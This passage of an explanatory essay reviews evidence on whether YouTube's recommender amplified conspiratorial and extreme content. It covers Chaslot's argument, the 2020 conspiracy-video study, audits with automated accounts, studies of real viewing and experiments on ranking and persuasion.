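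Google told TNW that it had been "unable to reproduce the results", as with most of AlgoTransparency's assertions, and that the project did not accurately reflect how recommendations work. Chaslot answered that he would like to know about any discrepancies, and that Google could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends. He added that a Google engineer had recently given a talk about correcting biases in YouTube that used as an example a video AlgoTransparency had already flagged. One shared example is weak support for the method as a whole, but Google's denial is also hard to assess because the company released neither its attempt to reproduce the results nor the data others would need to try.

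### The 2020 study of conspiracy videos

Chaslot's strongest evidence is the paper he wrote with Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid. They started from established channels, repeated the same measurement every day, and tested how well they could identify the videos they were counting.

Chaslot and his colleagues began with 250 of the most subscribed English-language channels and added whichever channels YouTube recommended most often from those, until they had 12,000. From these they kept a cluster of 1,103 news and information channels and added 43 more by hand. Each day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software took the latest video from each channel and recorded the first 20 suggestions shown beside it to a user with no viewing history. They kept the 1,000 most recommended videos of each day. In all they analysed more than 8 million recommendations.

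People could not watch that many videos, so Faddoul and colleagues built a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a video is to be conspiratorial. They trained it on 542 conspiracy videos and 568 others. To find the conspiracy videos, they looked for a main thesis that explained events as secret plots, contradicted the scientific consensus, relied on supposedly privileged information or could not be proved wrong. The classifier based its estimate for each new video on the transcript, title, description, tags and up to 200 of the top comments.

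Faddoul and colleagues tested the classifier on 340 hand-labelled videos. Of the videos it flagged as conspiratorial, 78% were (its precision), and it flagged 86% of the conspiratorial videos (its recall). They allowed for the errors by weighting each flagged video's recommendations by its probability of being conspiratorial. For example, a video that YouTube recommended 100 times and the classifier rated 70% likely to be conspiratorial counted as 70 conspiratorial recommendations. They ignored videos rated at or below 50%, which makes the totals conservative.

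The classifier's main weakness is its reliance on viewers' comments. The words in the comments and measures such as toxicity together made up 64% of the weight in the final score. A sober video about NASA could therefore score as conspiratorial if it attracted commenters who believe the moon landing was faked. Faddoul and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier sometimes labeled debunking videos as conspiracy videos. Correcting for the average error rate gives an accurate total only if such mistakes stay about as common over time and across channels.

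They calculated two rates. The raw rate is the percentage of recommendations that were conspiratorial. The weighted rate gives more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, so a recommendation beside a video with a million views counts a thousand times as much as one beside a video with a thousand views. Both rates peaked in late 2018, the raw rate at almost 10% and the weighted rate at about 6%. Both fell steadily from April 2019, and the raw rate briefly touched 3% around the beginning of June before rising again. By February 2020, the weighted rate was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced its changes.

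### What YouTube changed

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules, and less content that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, flat-earth videos and blatantly false claims about events such as 9/11. Human evaluators across the United States would judge videos using public guidelines, and their judgments would help train the recommender. The change would begin with a very small set of videos in the United States. YouTube said it would affect less than 1% of the content on the site, and that people could still find the videos by searching or subscribing.

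In June 2019 YouTube reported that viewing time from recommendations of borderline content had fallen by more than 50%. Jazwinska describes the same figure as a fall in the number of views, rather than viewing time, during a US test. The Business Standard's *YouTube 'actively promoting' videos spreading climate denialism* says that in December YouTube reported a 70% fall, this time in the average time US users spent watching such recommendations. CJR's *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020) pointed out that the company did not give exact numbers or define borderline content.

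Faddoul and colleagues considered these claims mostly consistent with their data. The large fall in the spring of 2019 supports YouTube, but the weighted rate rose steadily after May, while YouTube's reported reduction grew from 50% to 70%. Both trends could be real, because YouTube measured viewing, included personalized recommendations and used its own definition of the content. Without the underlying numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether those differences explain the discrepancy.

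The study also shows how selectively YouTube applied the policy. Ten channels' combined share of conspiratorial recommendations fell from more than 20% before April 2019 to less than 0.5% afterwards. Over the same period, the combined share of five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five mixed legitimate videos with conspiratorial ones. Because large channels like these can draw viewers from mainstream videos, their rise helps explain why the weighted rate recovered.

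The results differed just as sharply by topic. Faddoul and colleagues found no recommendations of conspiratorial videos about the coronavirus, although YouTube hosted many, and relatively few about the three subjects that YouTube had named. YouTube recommended videos about QAnon, prophecies of the end of the world and ancient aliens more often. The researchers concluded that YouTube could detect conspiracy theories well when it wanted to, and that deciding what to demote was a matter of policy more than technology.

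The study found few flat-earth videos, which fits poorly with the claim Chaslot made in November 2018, when the study was already collecting data. But most of the study period came after YouTube's change, and the study's software started from news and information channels, where a flat-earth video would be less likely to appear than after a search about the shape of the earth.

Faddoul and colleagues did not measure what anyone watched, so their data can't be used to test YouTube's defences about engagement and metrics, but they do bear on its claim that recommendations cover a range of opinions. The more conspiratorial a video was, the more conspiratorial the suggestions beside it tended to be, so someone who had just watched one conspiracy video was offered a narrower range than someone watching the news. This effect weakened over the year, roughly in line with the overall fall. Part of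 it may come from the classifier, because recommenders tend to connect videos that share an audience, and that audience is likely to comment on both in similar terms.

Faddoul and colleagues also conceded that YouTube overall no longer recommended videos more conspiratorial than the one just watched. This counts against the claim that its default recommendations lead viewers step by step towards extremes. It is more consistent with a filter bubble, in which a viewer keeps getting more of the same. The researchers expected personalization to strengthen that effect for people with a history of watching conspiracy videos, but they could not say whether the effect was stronger for conspiracy theories than for other subjects.

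### From recommendations to causes

All this evidence concerns the third premise of Chaslot's argument, that favoured content reaches more people, and it covers only what was recommended, not what people then watched. AlgoTransparency also states on its website that the algorithm's real objective is to maximize watch time and that this leads it to favour sensational content, but a crawl can't establish either statement.

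It makes sense to look for the influence of hyper-engaged users in the recommendations shown to a viewer with no history, because YouTube has to base these on how other people responded. If heavy users shape what everybody sees, their favourites should appear there. But the same videos would also appear if they held the average viewer's attention for longer, as in the shorter version of Chaslot's argument. Only YouTube could separate the two explanations, either by checking which users supplied the viewing time or by retraining the recommender with every user counted equally and comparing the results.

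The evidence on creators is just as indirect. Faddoul and colleagues suggested three possible reasons for the rebound after June 2019: creators had learned to get around the new policy, YouTube was trying to automate work people had done by hand, or it had relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. The first would support Chaslot's premise that creators adapt to what the system rewards, and the third, if falling engagement was the cause, would support his view that conspiracy theories keep people watching. The study did not count new uploads or measure engagement, so it gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations.

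The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes AlgoTransparency as an attempt to find out whether feedback loops exist. A loop should make the favoured content more common over time, which a daily record might show but a single crawl can't. The 2020 study recorded a rise in conspiratorial recommendations in late 2018. However, the study had been running for less than four months when YouTube announced its changes, and a few months of eventful news could have caused the same rise.

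## How other researchers received and tested the argument

Much of the later research on YouTube tests a different claim from Chaslot's. Tufekci, Lewis and Alfano's team responded to him by name, but most other teams asked whether recommendations lead viewers to extreme political videos, which is closer to Tufekci's version of the argument. They had no access to YouTube's training data, so they could not measure how much influence YouTube's heaviest users had. Most of their data date from after January 2019, when YouTube began to demote borderline videos, so they are weak evidence about the system Chaslot first criticized.

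### Supporters and critics

In her March 2018 essay, Tufekci cited Chaslot's research and her own experiment from the 2016 election. *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (Ingram, 2018) quotes her comparison of YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food. The diners' tastes adjust, they want more of it, and the managers say they are only serving what people want. Her analogy describes feedback through one person's changing tastes, whereas in Chaslot's argument a few heavy users change the recommendations everybody gets.

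Other supporters defended Chaslot in 2019, after YouTube's Neal Mohan said that extremity was not a signal that fed into its recommendations. They answered that a machine-learning system can be biased on a variable even when that variable is not an input. A program that American courts used to predict reoffending did not take race as an input, yet it labelled 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 24% of the white ones. A recommender could likewise favour extreme videos if they shared a trait that it rewarded, such as long viewing times. This answers Mohan's point about signals, but data are needed to establish whether extreme videos do hold viewers longer.

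Lewis objected in January 2020 that the focus on the algorithm overlooked creators and their audiences. She had earlier mapped a network of scholars, pundits and internet celebrities on YouTube whose politics, according to the Social Science Research Council, ranged from mainstream libertarianism and conservatism to overt white nationalism. They often appeared as guests on each other's channels, so a viewer could get from a moderate host to an extreme one without the recommender. Her objection is stronger against Tufekci than against Chaslot, because the feedback loop he describes also depends on what creators do.

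In *Right-Wing YouTube*, Munger and Phillips (2022) explained extreme content by supply and demand. One person can make an hour of video in an hour, and fans can pay for it directly through donations during live streams or monthly contributions. The psychologist Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month on the crowdfunding site Patreon before he deleted his account. On the demand side, Munger and Phillips argued that many viewers were already open to far-right ideas but had found little media that suited them. Like Chaslot, they described a market that rewards creators for attracting a small, devoted audience, but in their account much of the reward comes from the fans.

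Munger and Phillips also found that viewing of far-right channels had been falling since mid-2017, about a year and a half before YouTube announced its changes. Most of the recent growth came from mainstream conservatives. If Chaslot's loop had been driving far-right viewing, that viewing should have kept growing until YouTube intervened. But Google had said in June 2017 that it would stop recommending videos with inflammatory religious or supremacist content, so that earlier change may explain part of the fall. Munger and Phillips also worked from the network Lewis had mapped, so they could have missed viewers who moved to newer channels.

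### Audits with automated accounts

Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev concluded in late 2019 that YouTube's recommendations favoured mainstream channels over extreme ones. Critics replied that the pair had used accounts with no viewing history. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer* (2022), Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues argued that this method probably underestimates how often YouTube leads people to extreme content, because real viewers get personalized recommendations. They added that 16% of the pathways in Ledwich and Zaitsev's data led from moderate channels to extreme ones.

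The criticism is fair if the question is whether YouTube radicalizes individual viewers. But recommendations for people with no history are a reasonable place to look for the influence of heavy users, so Ledwich and Zaitsev's result is more relevant to Chaslot's argument than their critics allowed. The result counts against his argument, at least for the period after YouTube's changes.

Haroon's team created 100,000 automated accounts and trained each one by playing 30 seconds each of 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum. The accounts then followed up to 20 "up next" recommendations in a row. The researchers scored each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right) based on which politicians and other partisan figures were followed by the people who shared it on Twitter.

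In the 2022 version of the study, the average score of the left-wing videos that the most left-wing accounts watched moved from −0.80 to −0.86 along the trail, and the equivalent score for the most right-wing accounts moved from +0.78 to +0.83. The team concluded that YouTube directed such users to "increasingly radical content". In the published version, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) reported slightly smaller shifts, from −0.75 to −0.79 and from +0.77 to +0.79, and concluded instead that they were too small to matter much.

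The published version also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as politically problematic. The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of the accounts came across at least one. The list is broad, though, and includes socialist and religious conservative channels alongside QAnon and white nationalist ones.

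One of the team's smaller tests bears more directly on Chaslot's argument. They trained about thirty accounts on a mix of 40% very left-wing, 40% very right-wing and 20% centrist videos, and YouTube's homepage recommendations leaned heavily to the right. Chaslot would expect this if right-wing viewers were more active and carried more weight in the data, but it could also happen if YouTube had more right-wing political videos to recommend. The audit cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot show the effect of longer viewing, because every account watched every training video for the same 30 seconds.

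Researchers disagree about which way YouTube's recommendations lean politically. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, also used automated accounts, with six political personas from far left to far right, and came to the opposite conclusion. An audit's result can depend heavily on which videos the accounts watch and how the researchers classify the recommended videos.

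Alfano and colleagues ran their modified version of Chaslot's program in August and September 2019 on searches about six subjects. Three people then rated the 100 most recommended videos for each subject. Among the videos still available, the proportion with conspiratorial claims was:

| Subject of the search | Conspiratorial videos |
|---|---|
| "Gurus" such as Jordan Peterson and Ben Shapiro | 47.5% |
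| Natural foods | 11.5% |
| Firearms | 9.6% |
| Fitness | 7.2% |
| Martial arts | 3.4% |
| Tiny houses | 3.0% |

These figures include mild cases, in which a video claimed only that powerful forces were trying to influence its subject. Many ordinary political videos would meet that standard, which may help explain the high figure for gurus. Alfano and colleagues acknowledged that they had no neutral baseline, so they could not say whether YouTube promoted conspiracy theories more than another system would. Their results do show that conspiratorial recommendations were still easy to reach from some starting points several months after YouTube's changes.

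### How people reach extreme channels

Automated accounts click on whatever researchers tell them to, so other teams recorded what real people watched. In 2021, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published an analysis of browsing by more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. On average, people did not watch more radical content as a session went on, and what they watched on YouTube closely matched what they read elsewhere. Haroon and colleagues reported that, in the data, 8.5% of views of extreme videos came from the YouTube homepage and 31.8% from recommendations beside another video.

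Recommendations produced about 40% of these views, mostly in the years before YouTube's changes. This is well below the 70% that YouTube gives for all viewing, although YouTube's figure measures time rather than views. The recommender was an important route to extreme videos but, on these figures, does not seem to have been more important for them than for other videos.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) used data from 1,181 Americans whose browser extension logged both the videos they watched and the recommendations beside them between July and December 2020. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's, and "extremist" ones, such as former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke's.

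Most of the viewing of these channels came from a small group of people with high levels of racial and gender resentment, who often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other websites. Only 3% of participants who did not already subscribe to such a channel watched one of its videos after a recommendation. If that rate held for all American YouTube users, several million people would still have done so in about five months. Chen and colleagues regarded their figure as a minimum.

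Many participants had answered the questions about resentment in 2018, so their viewing in 2020 could not have caused those answers, though earlier viewing could have. Chen and colleagues noted that YouTube might have radicalized the most susceptible people before 2019. They also pointed out that the 70% fall YouTube reported in the viewing of borderline recommendations covered only channels the viewer did not subscribe to. The main audience often did subscribe, so the figure leaves out much of their viewing.

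Chen and colleagues presented their findings as evidence against "rabbit holes", and the findings do support that conclusion. But they also fit one part of Chaslot's argument well, because a few people watched most of the extreme content, as his account of hyper-engaged users requires. The data cannot show whether those people's viewing affected what YouTube recommended to anyone else.

Literature reviews can make the evidence look more one-sided than it is. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found that six of seven studies of extremist content implicated the recommender. One of the six was an earlier report by Chen's team, which later concluded that recommendations rarely brought new viewers to extreme channels. A study can implicate the recommender by finding any path from ordinary videos to extreme ones, even if few viewers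 follow it.

### Separating the viewer from the recommender

Even good viewing records leave it unclear what people would have watched if they had followed recommendations more or less often. To address this, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used 125 real viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022, most of which included a lot of far-right news. For each history, four automated accounts watched the first 60 videos. One then watched the next 60 videos the real person had chosen, while the other three selected from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always playing the top suggestion.

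The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan, on average, than those watched by the account that copied the person. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

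When the study appeared in PNAS in February 2024, Brown (2024) called it another blow to the idea that algorithms drive political dysfunction, in an article headlined *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*. The headline is too broad. The recommender made little difference for centrist viewers because they were already watching hardly any partisan content. The gap for far-right viewers may also be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers sorted the histories using all 120 videos. They therefore picked people partly because their second 60 videos were far-right, while the accounts that followed recommendations were not selected this way.

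Still, this is good evidence that by 2022 YouTube was not giving its most partisan viewers ever more of what they liked. It is weaker evidence about Chaslot's loop, because all four accounts used the same recommender, trained on the same user data. If heavy users had shifted everybody's recommendations, the shift would have affected all four accounts and would not have shown up as a difference between them.

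Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, tried to explain why audits kept finding that recommendations led to extreme content, while studies of real viewing found that recommendations were not the main source of it. They simulated 600 users and 600 videos on five topics from far left to far right. Each video had a utility for each user, a measure of how much that user valued it. The far-left and far-right videos appealed strongly to only a few users. The recommender suggested videos that similar users had watched.

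The researchers compared what users watched with what they would have watched if they had chosen from the whole catalogue according to their own tastes. For user *i* and topic *q*, that expected share is

*r*ᵢ_q = (total utility to *i* of the videos in *q*) / (total utility to *i* of all videos).

If left-wing videos are expected to make up 25% of what a user watches but actually make up 50%, the recommender has amplified them.

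When simulated users picked recommendations at random, they saw more and more of the extreme topics. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from 13%, about its share of the catalogue, to 17% after 20 steps. When users chose by preference, most ignored the extreme videos and the recommender learned from this, so extreme topics ended up below their expected share. The result depends on how niche the content is, not how extreme, so the same would happen with videos about Japanese carpentry.

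Ribeiro and colleagues offered the model as a possible explanation rather than a realistic picture of YouTube, and noted that it leaves out changes in users' preferences and creators' responses to what the recommender rewards. Chaslot's loop requires creators to respond, and it also requires preferences to change if it is to turn ordinary viewers into heavy ones. The model also has no real heavy users, since users make about 60 choices on average and about 95% of them make between 45 and 75. The recommender records only whether someone watched a video, not for how long. The model can therefore explain why audits and viewing records disagree, but it doesn't test whether a very active minority can steer the system.

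### Experiments on ranking and persuasion

The clearest evidence that ranking by engagement can favour divisive content comes from Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Among the political tweets, the two sets differed as follows:

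| Political tweets | Most recent | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Expressed hostility to the other political side | 38% | 46% |
| Came from the user's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Came from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets among them less than those in the chronological feed. This supports the simpler version of Chaslot's argument, that optimizing for engagement favours provocative content even when people would rather see something else. However, Twitter's ranking relied on different signals from YouTube's, and the experiment did not identify whose engagement had pushed the hostile tweets up. The experiment may also understate the effect, because people who have learned which kinds of tweets rank highly will write more of them, and those tweets also appear in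 the chronological feed.

The researchers then reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, mainly because the feed showed fewer tweets from the other side, but hostility towards the other side hardly changed. Chaslot's proposal to optimize for what people say they value could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

Researchers have also tested whether slanted YouTube recommendations change opinions. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people between 2021 and 2024. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some saw two recommendations from each side of the debate, while others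 saw three that agreed with the last video and one that did not.

The slanted lists changed people's choices but had little effect on their opinions. Most differences in policy attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero, and the two clear exceptions were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, which also had little effect on their opinions.

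The results for viewing time are more relevant to Chaslot's argument. In one experiment, slanted recommendations after a liberal video kept moderates watching for 7.3 minutes longer. In another, slanted recommendations after a conservative video made them leave 4.9 minutes sooner. So one-sided content does not always hold attention better, and its effect can depend on whether it suits the viewer.

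Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues stressed that they could not rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on small, vulnerable groups. For ethical reasons, they also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about cases like Brian's.

### Joining the links

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, proposed that researchers stop arguing over loosely defined terms and measure a loop with three links. What people engage with affects what the recommender shows them, what they see affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with next. They found evidence for each link in at least one setting, but the effects were often small, and researchers had measured them in ways too different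 to combine the results.

A feedback loop can be weak even if every link in it exists, because the links' effects multiply. If each of three links passes on half of the change before it, one full turn passes on an eighth (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). Even after endless turns, the total is only 1/(1 − 0.125), or about 1.14 times the original change. The total grows without limit only if each full turn passes on at least as much as it received.

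An experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, published in 2024, came closer than most to measuring the links between recommendations, viewing and attitudes together. Researchers nudged the recommender towards news and found that recommendations changed what people watched more than their viewing changed later recommendations. People watched more news, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

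Stray and colleagues suggested testing all three links on the same platform with the same measures. For example, a browser extension could play extreme videos in the background to see how recommendations change, and surveys could track what users come to believe. This would test Tufekci's loop better than Chaslot's, which also runs through other viewers and creators. The news-ranking experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues tested part of the link between viewers. To test the link through creators, researchers would need to compare uploads before and after a change in what the recommender rewards. YouTube's demotion of borderline videos in January 2019 was one such change, and researchers could study the channels that had depended on those recommendations.
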